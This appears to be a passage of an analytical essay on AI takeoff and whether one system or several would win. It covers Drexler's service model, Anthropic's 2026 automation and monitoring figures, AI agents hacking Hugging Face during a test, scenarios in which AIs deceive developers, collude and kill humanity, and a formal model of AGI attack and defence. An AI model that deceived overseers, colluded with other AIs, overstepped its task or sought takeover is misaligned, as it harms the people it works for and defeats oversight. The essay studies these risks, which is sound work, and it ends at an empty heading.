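To see how services would build other services, suppose a shipping company wants its safety manuals in Tagalog. The company describes what it wants to a service that interprets requests. This service asks questions, such as whether the readers are engineers or deckhands, and suggests a few designs with their likely costs. A person at the company chooses one.

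A building service then assembles a translator from a shared pool of trained language components, training methods and data from earlier projects. It trains the translator on manuals that people have already translated into Tagalog and scores it on accuracy and running cost.

Other services look for faults. One searches for sentences that make the translator leave out a warning. Another, trained on large collections of human opinions, predicts whether people would object to anything in the output. If the translator passes, the company installs copies on its ships, and these copies don't learn. Crews report mistakes, the developers collect reports from the whole fleet, and the building service trains a better replacement.

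The pool now also includes a list of ship terms, some difficult test sentences and perhaps a slightly better training method. The next client, who might want medicine leaflets in Tagalog, can use all of them.

AI services can speed up their own improvement when the client is an AI developer. Suppose a service spends eight weeks looking for a cheaper way to train AI, and nearly all of that time goes on test runs. It finds a method that halves the length of every run, so the next search takes four weeks. If each later search also finds a halving, the third takes two weeks, and any number of searches would be finished within sixteen weeks of the start. Developers could also replace the building service with a better one that it had helped to make. The technology would then improve explosively without any program editing itself. The sixteen-week limit assumes that every search finds as big an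 improvement as the last one, which may stop being true when the easy improvements run out.

Drexler argues that research will move in this direction. Anyone who takes advanced AI seriously expects it to automate all human tasks step by step. The parts of AI research that machines can't yet do are human tasks, so AI will automate them too, and each step will speed up the next. By 2017, programs were already designing parts of neural networks better than human experts could. People still had to define the range of designs to search, and he expected basic new ideas to depend on human insight for some time.

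In his talk, Drexler said a senior person at DeepMind had told him that choosing the settings for a training run, another laborious job, would always need human judgment. Drexler replied, "Do you take AI seriously or not?" DeepMind then published a paper in which a program chose the settings better than people did.

Human involvement could slow this loop down. Suppose a research project has five steps of 20 days each. If machines make four of the steps ten times faster and people still do the fifth, the project takes 28 days instead of 100. Even if the four steps took no time, it would still take 20 days. Drexler thinks human oversight need not slow basic research in this way, because a better training method doesn't affect the outside world until somebody builds a product with it. People could therefore let basic research run quickly and focus on the products, but only if the research system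 itself is safe to leave alone.

### Why a self-improving agent would add little

Drexler's case against the single agent begins with the order in which an AI would gain its abilities. In the usual takeover story, an AI first becomes good at improving AI and later at the skills it would need to seize control, such as strategy and deception. But once a system was good at improving AI, its developers could use it in their ordinary research, and they would also have earlier, weaker versions. They would have no strong reason to seal this ability inside one system that changes itself in ways they can't follow. By the time anyone could build the dangerous agent, the world would already have superhuman AI services.

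This argument resembles Christiano's claim that a weaker version usually comes first, and it has the same weakness. If an AI went within a few days from being a useful research assistant to being able to take over the world, its developers would have no time to build services with it. Drexler's argument works only if this transition takes long enough for people to use the weaker system.

Drexler also thinks training for a task makes a system narrower, much as designing a car for racing leaves it unable to carry a busload of passengers. If developers penalise a system for the computation it uses, training will remove abilities that don't help with its task. He writes that the components of AI development systems "will have no spare time to daydream about world domination." The penalty should prevent plans that have nothing to do with the task. It gives less protection against a harmful plan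 that would help the system score well, unless developers also penalise side effects, as Drexler recommends.

### Speed, winners and strikes

Drexler's model doesn't depend on any particular speed or require a sudden jump in technology. He thinks a research loop that uses less and less human work could speed up without any obvious limit, so a takeoff through services could be continuous and still very fast. He warns that ordinary AI dangers, such as crime, accidents and economic disruption, may come sooner than people expect.

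Drexler denies that one mind would be the source of progress, but a single group of people could still be in charge of a world without a unified AI agent. He says automated research is compatible with both strong and weak centralisation, so one company or government could own most of the AI services. The blocs in Sytsma's simulation and the country that outgrows the rest in Davidson's account could both run on such services.

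Drexler considers a takeover by a single AI possible but unlikely. In the London talk, he pointed out that an AI that wanted to take over the world would have to overthrow the government of China, presumably on the first try, while knowing little about Chinese surveillance or Chinese AI. He thinks an intelligent system wouldn't recommend such a plan. He also argues that many superintelligent systems need not collude against people, and that a well-prepared world could use AI to defend itself against a dangerous agent that appeared later.

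This answer assumes that China would have AI of roughly comparable quality. If one project had pulled several months ahead during a very fast takeoff, China's AI might not be much of an obstacle. Drexler's confidence that a strike would fail therefore depends on no project getting that far ahead, which his model doesn't guarantee. Asked whether a state could use AI services to take over the world, he answered, "Maybe so," and called it very risky.

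### The dangers that remain

Drexler worries more about what people will do with AI than about what AI will do by itself. He named instability as the greatest threat in the next 10 or 20 years. Propaganda written by AI could push elections in strange directions, and an arms race could end in nuclear war. Somebody could also take a system trained to hack computers and release it on the networks a country depends on.

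Some harmful services would be popular. Drexler mentions games that AI has made more addictive and messages designed to appeal to people whether or not they are true. He also describes XiaoIce, a chatbot trained to form supportive emotional relationships with people and to keep them talking as long as possible. A company selling such a service would be giving customers what they asked for. Drexler thinks this problem may be impossible to solve fully because it is partly a disagreement about values.

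Drexler thinks AI services would make the dangerous kind of agent easier to build. So many people want to build AGI that he expects somebody to do it unless others actively prevent it. He hopes that superhuman services will exist by then and could help people understand and contain AGI. CAIS is therefore partly a forecast about which kind of AI will come first and partly advice about which kind to build.

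### Would one general agent do better?

A questioner at the London talk asked whether a system that combined general learning with ability at everything would be more useful than separate services. Drexler agreed that general learning algorithms were plausible, but he doubted that training one system on everything was a coherent idea. He asked what single score could reward it for such separate tasks as organic chemistry, ancient Greek and controlling a tennis-playing robot. In his view, a user would deal with one service that learned their wishes and called on the others, so the services together might look like a single assistant from outside.

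In 2016, the writer Gwern Branwen made a more general case for agents. He argued that an AI that only advises people has to wait for them to act, so a competitor whose AI acts directly will be faster. He also thought such an AI would learn better, because it could choose its own experiments and decide what to compute. Drexler can accept much of this, since his services include agents that act on their own, and choosing experiments could be a service too. The two disagree about how broad an agent's goals need to be and how often a person has to approve its actions.

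Drexler uses war as a hard test case. Soldiers would want machines to handle tactics, where a fraction of a second matters. Strategy unfolds more slowly, so commanders could ask for several plans and compare their likely civilian deaths and effects on international opinion. He thinks commanders would insist on choosing because they wouldn't want to give up power. In Critch's scenario, company boards do give up power, to save time. Drexler is probably right about decisions that leaders make a few times a year. But a company makes thousands of smaller decisions every day, and together these can settle its direction before the board is given a choice.

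Another questioner asked when a service with higher-level goals would become an agent. Drexler admits there is no sharp line. People could turn ordinary services into a dangerous agent by giving them an open-ended goal, such as making as much money as possible, and he calls this a particularly difficult problem.

Services might together begin to behave like an agent without anyone intending it. Drexler takes this seriously because evolution produced human beings from animals with much simpler minds. He expects developers to see many small failures of this kind and learn which combinations of services to avoid. This should help with failures that people notice, but it would do little about hidden ones, such as the undiscovered frauds in Christiano's story.

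### What language models changed

Large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, contradicted part of Drexler's forecast. He had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, but one general model could translate, summarise, write software and answer medical questions. His question about the single score also had a partial answer. Predicting the next word of a huge collection of text is one task, but a system can't do it well without learning some chemistry and ancient Greek.

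In 2023 Drexler reconsidered the report section by section. He acknowledged that general agents might be easier to build than he had thought, and that language models had significantly weakened, but in his view not defeated, his argument that a single general system would be too complicated. He was also uneasy that people could prompt a language model to play many characters, including an AI that plans to conquer the world.

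But he thought the basic model still fitted. Developers adapted general models to narrow jobs through further training and instructions, which made the models cheaper and more reliable at those jobs. Learning and use also remained separate, since a model could do its work without learning from it. His advice shifted from building narrow systems to arranging general ones carefully. He favoured what he called an open agency, in which separate systems with limited roles do the work that others would give to a single agent. He still expected people with bad intentions to be the main threat.

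The revised version gives up part of Drexler's original safety argument, which relied partly on services lacking dangerous abilities. A narrow translator can't plan a coup, but a general model restricted to translation might be able to, so safety depends more on the limits people place around the model.

### Inside one laboratory in 2026

The best public evidence about AI doing AI research comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In September 2026 it published its R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of its AI research and development Claude does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the index uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). Anthropic based its estimate on internal records, including workplace messages on Slack.

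| Level | What the AI does | Share of Anthropic's AI research and development, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AL5 | Finds a problem, then develops, tests and releases a solution without people | None |
| AL4, "leads" | Does most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises | 26% |
| AL3, "collaborates" | Does large parts of a task under close human direction | More than 64% |
| AL0 to AL2 | Does less than this, or nothing | Less than 10% |

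The AL4 share rose from below 1% in February to 26% six months later. The index is a prototype, and a company grading its own work from its own records could easily misjudge the boundary between "collaborates" and "leads". Still, the rise is too large for a few doubtful cases to explain, unless the grading itself changed.

Much of Anthropic's internal use of AI looks like Drexler's loop. In August, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. At the "leads" level, a person sets the task and the AI does most of it under supervision. This is a service in Drexler's sense, although a general model provides it.

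Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) defines recursive self-improvement differently, as an AI system designing and developing its own successor fully autonomously, and says, "We are not there yet." By that definition, zero work at AL5 means the process hasn't begun. In Drexler's model, it began years ago and has been speeding up since, with people still doing some of the steps. His description seems more useful for forecasting, because progress can become very fast long before AI does every step. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, but concluded that AI couldn't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

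The figures give less support to Drexler's claim that oversight need not slow research. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review had become the constraint at Anthropic, much like the fifth step in the calculation above. Drexler could answer that the company chose to have people check code inside the research process. But that code runs the research system, and someone has to make sure the system is safe to run unsupervised. A company in a race will be tempted to remove human review first.

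Automated systems already do most of the monitoring. According to Mint, a monitor checks every action by the agents before it takes effect, usually within seconds. In August it blocked over 21,000 of more than a billion decisions, or about one in 47,000. A slower system flags roughly 100,000 records of agents' work each week for further automated review, and about 50 of these reach a person. Drexler recommended automated monitoring of this kind. These figures don't measure how much the monitors missed.

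Drexler's safeguards also depend on independent critics with different training. If most of the agents and their monitors are versions of the same model, they may share blind spots, and 30,000 copies would then check each other much less effectively than 30,000 separate services.

Drexler hoped that developers would use powerful services to make AI safer as well as better. In a sample week in July, Anthropic used about 6% of its computing power for AI research and development on safety work, or about 12% of the part that AI was driving. According to Raj in *AI is now building AI*, the company cautions that safety research can take a lot of time without needing as much computing power as training a leading model.

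An incident at OpenAI the same summer is harder to fit into his model. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI paused some training after finding that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents were taking a cybersecurity test, a very limited task. METR investigated the break-in and concluded in August 2026 that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. Drexler had argued that training for a limited task removes behaviour that doesn't help with it. But breaking into another company's computers could help with this task, and the task's limits didn't stop the agents from acting outside it.

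## Fast takeoff with several systems abreast

In Drexler's model, a fast takeoff doesn't require an agent with large goals of its own. But a fast takeoff could also produce several such agents at about the same time. In Critch's "flash economy" story, for example, AI-run businesses transform the world within about a year. *AI 2027* describes, month by month, a race between an American and a Chinese system.

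### Critch's flash economy

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* describes a fictional company, CoinMart, that launches a digital currency. To encourage people to use the currency, CoinMart releases free software that can bargain in ordinary language. Developers use the software to build decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs), programs that do business without human managers. The DAOs search the web for profitable deals between companies, arrange them by email and keep a cut. There are five DAOs by day 30 and dozens by day 60.

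Better bargaining would earn the DAOs more, so they pay human companies for computing power to experiment with. By day 90 many of them can predict how human institutions will behave, including the stock market, and many start their own AI research. One DAO sets up anonymous news sites, which publish true facts that make companies more willing to deal with DAOs. Between days 120 and 180, other DAOs copy the idea with similar success. This copying helps explain why no DAO gets far ahead of the rest early on. The whole change takes months, which is quick by any past standard but still leaves time for a good method to spread. Critch takes no position on exactly how fast this could happen.

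At first nearly everyone is pleased. A DAO that has done well on the stock market buys control of large property companies and builds free houses, initially 10,000 a day and 100,000 a day by the end of the first year. Many homeowners get free cars and yachts so that they won't ask for regulation. Early in the second year, a DAO persuades every nuclear power to give up its weapons, in part by sending armed drones to pressure some of the leaders.

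Three DAOs then begin covering the Earth with factories that build more factories. Each factory takes about six hours to assemble and produces five more a day until its materials run out. One DAO starts to expand faster than the other two. To avoid a conflict, the three agree to divide the Earth and the space above it into three cone-shaped sectors, and each fortifies its own sector in case of a later war. By the time people agree that something is wrong, they can't stop the factories, and humanity dies out as it does in the slower production web.

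Critch thinks factories of this kind are more likely with several competitors than with a single ruler. One AI could build them too, but competition favours whoever produces fastest. The agreement between the three DAOs is harder to accept, because Critch doesn't explain why the leader would settle for a third of the planet when it could wait until it was strong enough to take the rest.

### The rivals in *AI 2027*

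*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose competitors are three to nine months behind. The main Chinese project, DeepCent, closes much of the gap by stealing the weights of OpenBrain's model Agent-2. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with them and enough chips can run it.

| Date in the scenario | DeepCent's lag | What lies behind it |
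|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | Six months | China has about 12% of the world's AI computing power |
| August 2027 | Two months | China stole Agent-2 in February, but AI speeds up its research 10-fold, against 25-fold at OpenBrain |
| November 2027 | Three months | OpenBrain has more computing power and a much better model, Agent-5 |

In September 2027, OpenBrain's Agent-4 becomes better than any human at AI research, and its developers find signs that it is working against them. In the "race" ending, one of the story's two, a committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, which designs Agent-5 to serve Agent-4 instead of people. By early 2028 the Chinese system, DeepCent-2, is slightly superhuman too. Its goals differ from Agent-5's, but it recognises what Agent-5 is doing because it would do the same. The two agree to support each other against the humans.

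Each system then convinces its own country's military that the other country is building terrifying weapons, and both militaries give AI more control. In 2029 the two governments make peace and agree to replace both AIs with a new one, Consensus-1, which is supposed to want both countries to flourish. But the two AIs design it and give it a compromise between their own goals. In mid-2030 Consensus-1 kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

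The race ending begins with several systems and finishes with one, which carries out a decisive strike, although neither of the original rivals defeats the other.

In the "slowdown" ending, the committee votes the other way. OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4 and builds an AI that does what its developers intend, and loses its lead as a result. The president then arranges for OpenBrain to buy most of the computing power of five trailing American companies. This raises its share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%, and it slowly moves ahead again. In July 2028 DeepCent-2 secretly offers to betray China in return for part of outer space. OpenBrain's system, Safer-4, accepts, and its side gets most of space because it is stronger.

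Neither AI trusts the other, so they need a way to enforce the treaty. In this ending too they design a Consensus-1, but here its first duty is to enforce the treaty, whatever orders or retraining it later receives. They also design chips that can run nothing else, and both countries gradually replace their old chips with these. The treaty can hold without anyone finding every old chip, because once most of the chips on both sides are the new kind, a government that wanted to break it would first have to win a civil war.

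Kokotajlo and colleagues never meant the dates in *AI 2027* as firm predictions. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median forecast for the intelligence explosion moved from 2027 to 2028 while they were working on the scenario, but they kept 2027 because he still thought it the most likely single year. In the scenario, AI takes over all of OpenBrain's coding in March 2027. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) uses a similar milestone, when a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo's median for this had by then moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and AI Futures Project shortened its forecasts slightly in its next update.

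These revisions are mostly about when a takeoff would start. In the scenario, AI takes about a year to go from doing most of a research engineer's job to beating all humans at everything, which is already near the slow end of "fast". Kokotajlo and colleagues thought this could plausibly go five times faster or five times slower, and a five-year takeoff would no longer be fast.

### What keeps rivals level

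Rivals can stay level if they share their methods. Critch's DAOs all start from the same free software. OpenBrain's staff go to parties and share houses with people from other AI companies, and many of its discoveries are simple enough to explain aloud.

Theft can transfer much more at once, because whoever steals a model that does research also gains a research workforce. In the AI 2027 scenario, China could speed up its research by nearly 50% in early 2026 by stealing Agent-1.

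Both routes become harder to use as the takeoff goes on. After the theft, OpenBrain closes many of its data centres' fast internet connections, so copying the much larger Agent-3 would take more than three months. In August 2027 the White House wiretaps OpenBrain's staff and catches the last Chinese spy. Staff who change jobs can pass on only what they understand. By June of that year most of OpenBrain's staff can no longer contribute anything useful, and the AIs that have replaced them don't change employers.

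Similar computing power probably keeps rivals level for longer. In September 2027, OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of Agent-4, each thinking about 50 times as fast as a person. Yet its software improves only about 50 times faster than it would without AI, because the company doesn't have enough computing power to run all the experiments the copies could use. If the number of experiments limits progress, two projects with equal computing power should advance at similar rates even if one has somewhat cleverer researchers. In August, DeepCent has half of OpenBrain's computing power and progresses about half as fast.

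One company could also contain many equally capable systems, since it runs many copies of its best model. Kokotajlo and colleagues treat these copies as a single actor. They expect copies of one model to have far fewer factions than a human organisation, and in their story an individual Agent-4 doesn't mind being shut down. But this unity partly depends on communication. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain locks the copies' shared memory and questions earlier versions of Agent-4 separately, so they can't agree on a story and their lies contradict one another. Older models in the same company also fall behind quickly. OpenBrain uses Agent-3 to monitor Agent-4, but Agent-4 is soon much too capable for this to work.

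Real companies may be closer together than the ones in *AI 2027*. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) starts from the fact that several companies were competing for the lead at the beginning of 2026, and it puts two American rivals one month behind OpenBrain. The rivals soon merge, partly because they are worried about OpenBrain's safety practices, and the president then sells them most of OpenBrain's computing power. Within one country, a merger or government action could reduce several leaders to one before any had time to outgrow the others.

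### Do small leads grow?

Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, doubts that a group of near-equals could last through an intelligence explosion. He distinguishes three scenarios for what happens once AI does most AI research. In the first, progress explodes before AI has had much effect on the world. In the second, progress explodes after AI has already changed the economy a great deal. In the third, progress doesn't explode, perhaps because computing power is scarce.

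Larsen thinks lasting multipolar outcomes would come mostly from the third world. In the first, whichever system makes the jump earliest wins. In the second, a project that is slightly better at research improves faster, which makes it better still, until it has left the others behind. He also thinks the third world is unlikely, because running a trained AI takes little compute compared with training it. A company could therefore run a huge number of AI researchers, and they would find easy improvements that humans had missed.

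Larsen's argument conflicts with scenarios that treat speed and the number of leaders as separate. The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, for example, sorts its futures by whether AI research drives rapid growth or levels off, and by whether one actor or several dominate. If he is right, a future with rapid growth and several leaders would soon have only one leader.

The main reply, which Kokotajlo illustrates with two cars, is that a lead can grow in abilities without growing in time. This also holds for compounding growth. Suppose two of Critch's DAOs each begin with one factory, but one starts a day earlier. If every factory builds five more each day, the number of factories multiplies by six daily. On the third day the leader has 216 factories and the follower has 36. On the seventh day they have 279,936 and 46,656. The difference has grown from 180 to more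 than 233,000, but the follower still reaches each number one day after the leader.

The same is true of accelerating growth. If two projects follow the same path and one starts two months late, it stays two months behind. The lag grows only if the leader's path is better, for example because the leader has more chips or sabotages its rival. Both happen in *AI 2027*. In the slowdown ending, American cyberattacks first slow China's progress by about 25% and later by 40%.

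The lag can also stop mattering if progress reaches a ceiling. Kokotajlo and colleagues give the example of software improvements that human researchers would exhaust in five to ten years. AI that made progress 100 times faster would exhaust them in about three to five weeks. By the time a rival two months behind reached the same limit, the leader might have gained little more.

The reply doesn't show that several systems would survive, because a leader could use its growing advantage in abilities to stop a rival before it caught up. But the leader would need more than compounding to do that, such as an attack or a monopoly on chips. Larsen's argument is therefore strongest if better research also helps the leader get more chips or keep its discoveries secret. His own scenario partly supports him, since the race ending leaves one system, but only because the two rivals agree to merge.

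Another participant in the discussion suggested that AIs might hold back from further self-improvement because each would have to make sure that its successor shared its goals. If they agreed to slow down and respect one another's boundaries, several could survive, although their progress might still look extremely fast to people.

### When no system is on people's side

Rival AIs might limit one another's power, but this wouldn't protect people if all the AIs were misaligned. In the flash economy, the DAOs fortify their sectors against one another, and the same defences stop humans from shutting the DAOs down. In the race ending, the rivalry between America and China gives each AI a reason to ask for control of more weapons.

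Rivalry could be fatal even if the AIs did what people told them. In Critch's "flash war", two countries build AI systems to detect an attack and retaliate by destroying the enemy and its allies. One system malfunctions and starts a war that kills everyone. In another version, people make the final decision, but they launch the attack because the system gives them false information. Critch notes that a slower war would give peacemakers more chances to step in.

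People do better in stories where at least one system is aligned. In the AI Futures Project scenario, an American system called Elara-3 is aligned, but Agent-4 and the Chinese system Deep-2 aren't. The two misaligned systems gain influence over weapons in many countries but estimate only a 10% chance of taking over the world. They offer to leave the Earth alone if they can share space. Deep-2 gets 50% of it, Agent-4 gets 25%, and Elara-3 manages the other 25% for the United States and its allies. Elara-3's side would probably win a war, but it accepts the smaller share to avoid the deaths a war would cause. Kokotajlo finds this turn of events a bit too fast and too optimistic, although he says similar things often happen in the exercises his group runs.

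More developers could make it more likely that at least one AI is aligned. If three developers each had an independent 30% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 66%, but the chance that all three did would be only about 3%. The same scenario's author is unsure whether aligned systems could then stop the misaligned ones. More competitors would also make each company more reluctant to slow down for safety, though they would probably release powerful AI sooner, which would alert the public to the danger.

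The chances wouldn't really be independent either, because shared methods and stolen models also spread flaws. The Chinese project in *AI 2027* builds on a stolen American model, and all of Critch's DAOs start from the same software. But sharing could spread solutions too, since Elara-3 turns out well partly because its developers use a rival's safety research.

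## What decides whether one system wins

A leader whose abilities keep growing still has to use them before its rivals can protect themselves. Whether it can depends on how long an attack takes to prepare, how long a defence takes, and how far behind the rivals are. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's *The polarity problem* builds a simple model from these three durations, in which the length of the takeoff makes no difference.

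### The lag–attack–defence model

The model has two AGIs, a leader and a follower, and both want power. In this model, takeoff is the period from when an AGI comes into existence until it is pursuing its own goals and can plan and carry out an attack or a defence. An attack is anything that permanently disempowers another actor that has no defence ready. As soon as its own takeoff ends, the leader starts preparing its attack and the follower starts preparing its defence.

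Suppose each takeoff lasts 3 months and the follower starts 4 months after the leader. An attack takes 12 months to prepare and a defence takes 6. The leader can attack in month 15 (3 + 12), but the follower's defence is ready in month 13 (4 + 3 + 6), so both survive. If each takeoff lasted 30 months, the leader could attack in month 42 and the follower's defence would be ready in month 40. Both dates are 27 months later, so both systems still survive.

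In general, one system wins if

takeoff + attack < lag + takeoff + defence

The takeoff time appears on both sides, so it cancels and leaves

attack < lag + defence

The follower survives only if an attack takes longer to prepare than a defence by more than the lag. In the example, an attack takes 6 months longer and the lag is 4 months, so the follower's defence is ready first. Bostrom compares the gaps between projects with the length of a takeoff but leaves out these preparation times. A leader could finish its takeoff alone and still be too slow to attack, while a leader only a week ahead could win if it could prepare an attack quickly enough.

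### Putting probabilities on the three durations

Nobody knows how long any of this would take, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest two ways of working with guesses. One is to guess only whether the lag, the attack or the defence would take longest. If the lag is longer than the attack, the leader strikes before the follower has finished its takeoff. If the defence takes longer than the attack, the leader wins however small its lead is. Both systems can survive only if the attack takes longer than both the lag and the defence.

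In one example, a person expects a lag of months and expects attacks and defences to take days, with a defence taking about half as long as an attack. This person assigns a 92% probability to the lag or the defence being longer than the attack. On that estimate, the probability that one system wins is at least 92%. In the remaining 8% of cases, one system may or may not win.

The other method gives each duration a bell-shaped (normal) distribution. The mean is the best guess, and the standard deviation shows how uncertain it is. In this table the standard deviations are in brackets, and all the durations are in the same unit, such as days.

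| Example | Lag | Attack | Defence | Probability that one system wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long lag, quick attack | 60 (3) | 6 (1) | 3 (1) | About 1 |
| Shorter lag, slow attack | 15 (3) | 30 (3) | 3 (1) | About 0.003 |

The 0.003 is the probability that the lag plus the defence time minus the attack time is above zero, in which case one system wins. The mean of this total is 15 + 3 − 30 = −12. If the three durations vary independently, its standard deviation is √(3² + 3² + 1²) = √19, or about 4.36. Zero is therefore 12 ÷ 4.36 = 2.75 standard deviations above the mean, and the total exceeds it about 3 times in 1,000. In the example with the long lag, the mean is 57 and the standard deviation is about 3.3, so a total below zero is practically impossible.

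These probabilities depend heavily on how sure the forecaster is. If the standard deviations of the lag and the attack time in the second row were 9 instead of 3, the probability would be about 17%. The durations are also probably not independent, because whatever speeds up attacks could speed up defences too.

### Does speed really drop out?

Takeoff time cancels out, but the speed of attack and defence after takeoff still affects whether one system wins. In one of Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's examples, an attack takes 100 days, a defence takes 50 and the follower lags by 51, so the leader wins by a day. They then suppose that people limit the resources AGIs can use, which makes attacks and defences both take 50% longer. The attack now takes 150 days, but the lag is still 51, so the follower is ready after 51 + 75 = 126 days and both survive.

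Speeding both sides up has the opposite effect. The table starts from the earlier example, with durations in months.

| Case | Attack | Defence | Lag | Lag + defence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 12 | 6 | 4 | 10 | Both survive |
| Attack and defence ten times faster | 1.2 | 0.6 | 4 | 4.6 | One wins |
| Lag ten times shorter too | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 | Both survive |

A fast takeoff would probably make attacks and defences fast, since the same abilities would help with both. A fast takeoff therefore favours a single winner unless lags shrink too. In this example, the lag would have to fall below 0.6 months, or about 18 days.

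According to Kokotajlo's corrected argument, the lag between projects should shrink when they share most of their ideas. In his model, a tenfold speed-up would cut a four-month lag to about 15 days if the leader found 10% of its new ideas itself, and to about 24 days if it found 30%. The follower would survive only in the 10% case.

Whether one system wins also depends on how sudden progress is. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect shorter lags when many projects are competing, because one is more likely to be close behind the leader. But if ability grows in unpredictable jumps, the first project to make a jump could be far ahead until another project makes the same jump. A quick but continuous takeoff could therefore have several survivors, while a slower one with a big jump could have one winner.

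AI might not speed up attacks and defences equally. An AI might write a computer virus ten times faster, but people would still need months to replace old equipment in thousands of power stations. If an attack took 1.2 months and a defence still took 6, the leader would win even with a one-day lead. If the attack needed new factories and the defence needed only a software update, the follower could survive being much further behind.

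### Is it easier to attack or to defend?

The offence–defence balance is how easy attacking is compared with defending. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein rely mainly on computer security research because they expect AIs to fight partly by hacking each other.

Suppose a program has 100 flaws, all equally hard to find. The attacker finds one at random, and the defender finds and fixes one. There is a 99% chance that they found different flaws, so the attack works. If each of them finds 99 flaws, there is still a 99% chance that the attacker knows about the one the defender missed. The defender is safe only after fixing all 100. So small budgets tend to favour the attacker, while a large enough budget may favour the defender, an effect Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe described in 2019.

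Two AIs trained in similar ways would probably find many of the same flaws, which would help the defender. Engineers could also use AI to find and fix flaws before any AGI exists. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein recommend this, partly because it would also make it harder for a misaligned AGI to take power from people. Still, they tentatively expect attacks to be quicker than defences, which in their model is enough to produce a single winner whatever the lag.

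They don't think the model fits a conflict between an AGI and humanity. Humanity has no takeoff of its own, so there is no obvious way to measure its lag, and the conflict would probably look more like an ordinary war than a hacking contest. The model can therefore help predict whether one AI would defeat the others, but not whether it could then defeat humanity.

### What happens without the assumptions

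The simple model works only because Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume a lot about how AGIs behave. They drop some of these assumptions and examine the others more briefly.

| Assumption | What they find without it |
|---|---|
| The leader always attacks and the follower always defends | The follower nearly always defends, and the leader usually attacks unless failure would cost it a lot |
| Only the leader can attack | Little changes, because the leader could strike while the follower was preparing its own attack |
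| Each AGI knows which of them is ahead | Both become more likely to defend |
| There are only two AGIs | A single winner becomes less likely as the number grows |
| An attack succeeds whenever the defence isn't ready, and fails otherwise | The course of the takeoff could matter |
| There is only one round of conflict | They leave this for later work |
| Neither AGI knows what the other has chosen | A follower that could see an attack coming would be sure to expect one, and the leader would have to allow for that |
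| The AGIs can't bargain | Both might survive, but they doubt that a bargain would hold |
| All takeoffs last equally long | Takeoff time no longer cancels exactly |

A leader has less reason to attack if failure would be worse for it. For example, a leader that values winning at 100, leaving the follower alone at 20 and a failed attack at 0 would attack if it thought its chance of success was above 20%. If a failed attack would bring retaliation that it values at −300, it would need a chance above 80%. Trade could have a similar effect, since the leader would lose a trading partner if it attacked and failed.

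Uncertainty about who is ahead also discourages attacks. Suppose an attack takes 6 months, a defence takes 3 and the leader is 6 months ahead, but an AGI thinks it is equally likely to be the leader or the follower. If it is the leader, its attack will succeed. If it is the follower, its attack will fail because the leader will have had plenty of time to defend, and it will have spent time attacking that it could have used to protect itself. An attack therefore has only a 50% chance of success, and failure could destroy the AGI.

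Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest giving AGIs less information about their rivals. Political scientists often think wars are less likely when each side knows how strong the other is, but this depends on the two sides being able to make a deal and keep to it. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein doubt that AGIs could do this, because the leader would still gain by attacking after the follower had made its concessions.

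A leader with several rivals has to beat all of them. If it had an independent 90% chance against each of five, its chance of beating them all would be about 59%. It would also have to divide its resources among five attacks. This is one reason Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think more AGI projects would make it more likely that several systems survive. They tentatively prefer that outcome because some of them might be on people's side. But they admit that more projects would also make it harder for humanity to decide not to build AGI.

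### How takeoff time comes back

Takeoff time cancels out only if both systems take equally long. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein mention that an aligned AGI might be slightly less capable because it has to meet extra constraints, so its takeoff might be slower. Suppose the follower's takeoff lasts 10% longer than the leader's, and the other durations are still 12, 6 and 4 months. If the leader's takeoff lasts 3 months, it can attack in month 15 and the follower is ready in month 13.3, so both survive. If the leader's takeoff lasts 30 months, it can attack in month 42 and the follower isn't ready until month 43. The 30-month takeoff produces a single winner because it delays the follower by 3 months instead of 0.3.

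Bostrom thinks a takeoff that speeds up towards the end would help the leader because the gap in ability would grow. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein reply that in their simple model an attack's success depends only on whether the defence is ready. But they accept that Bostrom could be right if the more capable side is more likely to win.

Whether faster progress favors a single winner again depends on whether the follower's lag shrinks. Suppose each side's chance of winning is proportional to its ability. If ability doubles every 12 months, a leader four months ahead is 1.26 times as able as its follower and has a 56% chance. If ability doubles ten times as fast and the lag is still four months, the leader is about ten times as able and has a 91% chance. If the lag also shrinks tenfold, the leader's chance is again 56%.

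The model also assumes that the follower does nothing until its own takeoff ends. A government whose AI companies had fallen behind could act sooner, using the spies, soldiers or missiles it already had. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that states might risk nuclear war to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis. The paper argues that this would be especially likely if they could see the rival's AI improving explosively.

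A slow takeoff would give such a government more time. If it needed six months to prepare, it could act before a leader finished a three-month takeoff and a twelve-month attack. It would be too late if the leader did both ten times faster, in about six weeks. So a slow takeoff could prevent a single winner, but it could also lead to war.

### How far apart developers were in 2026

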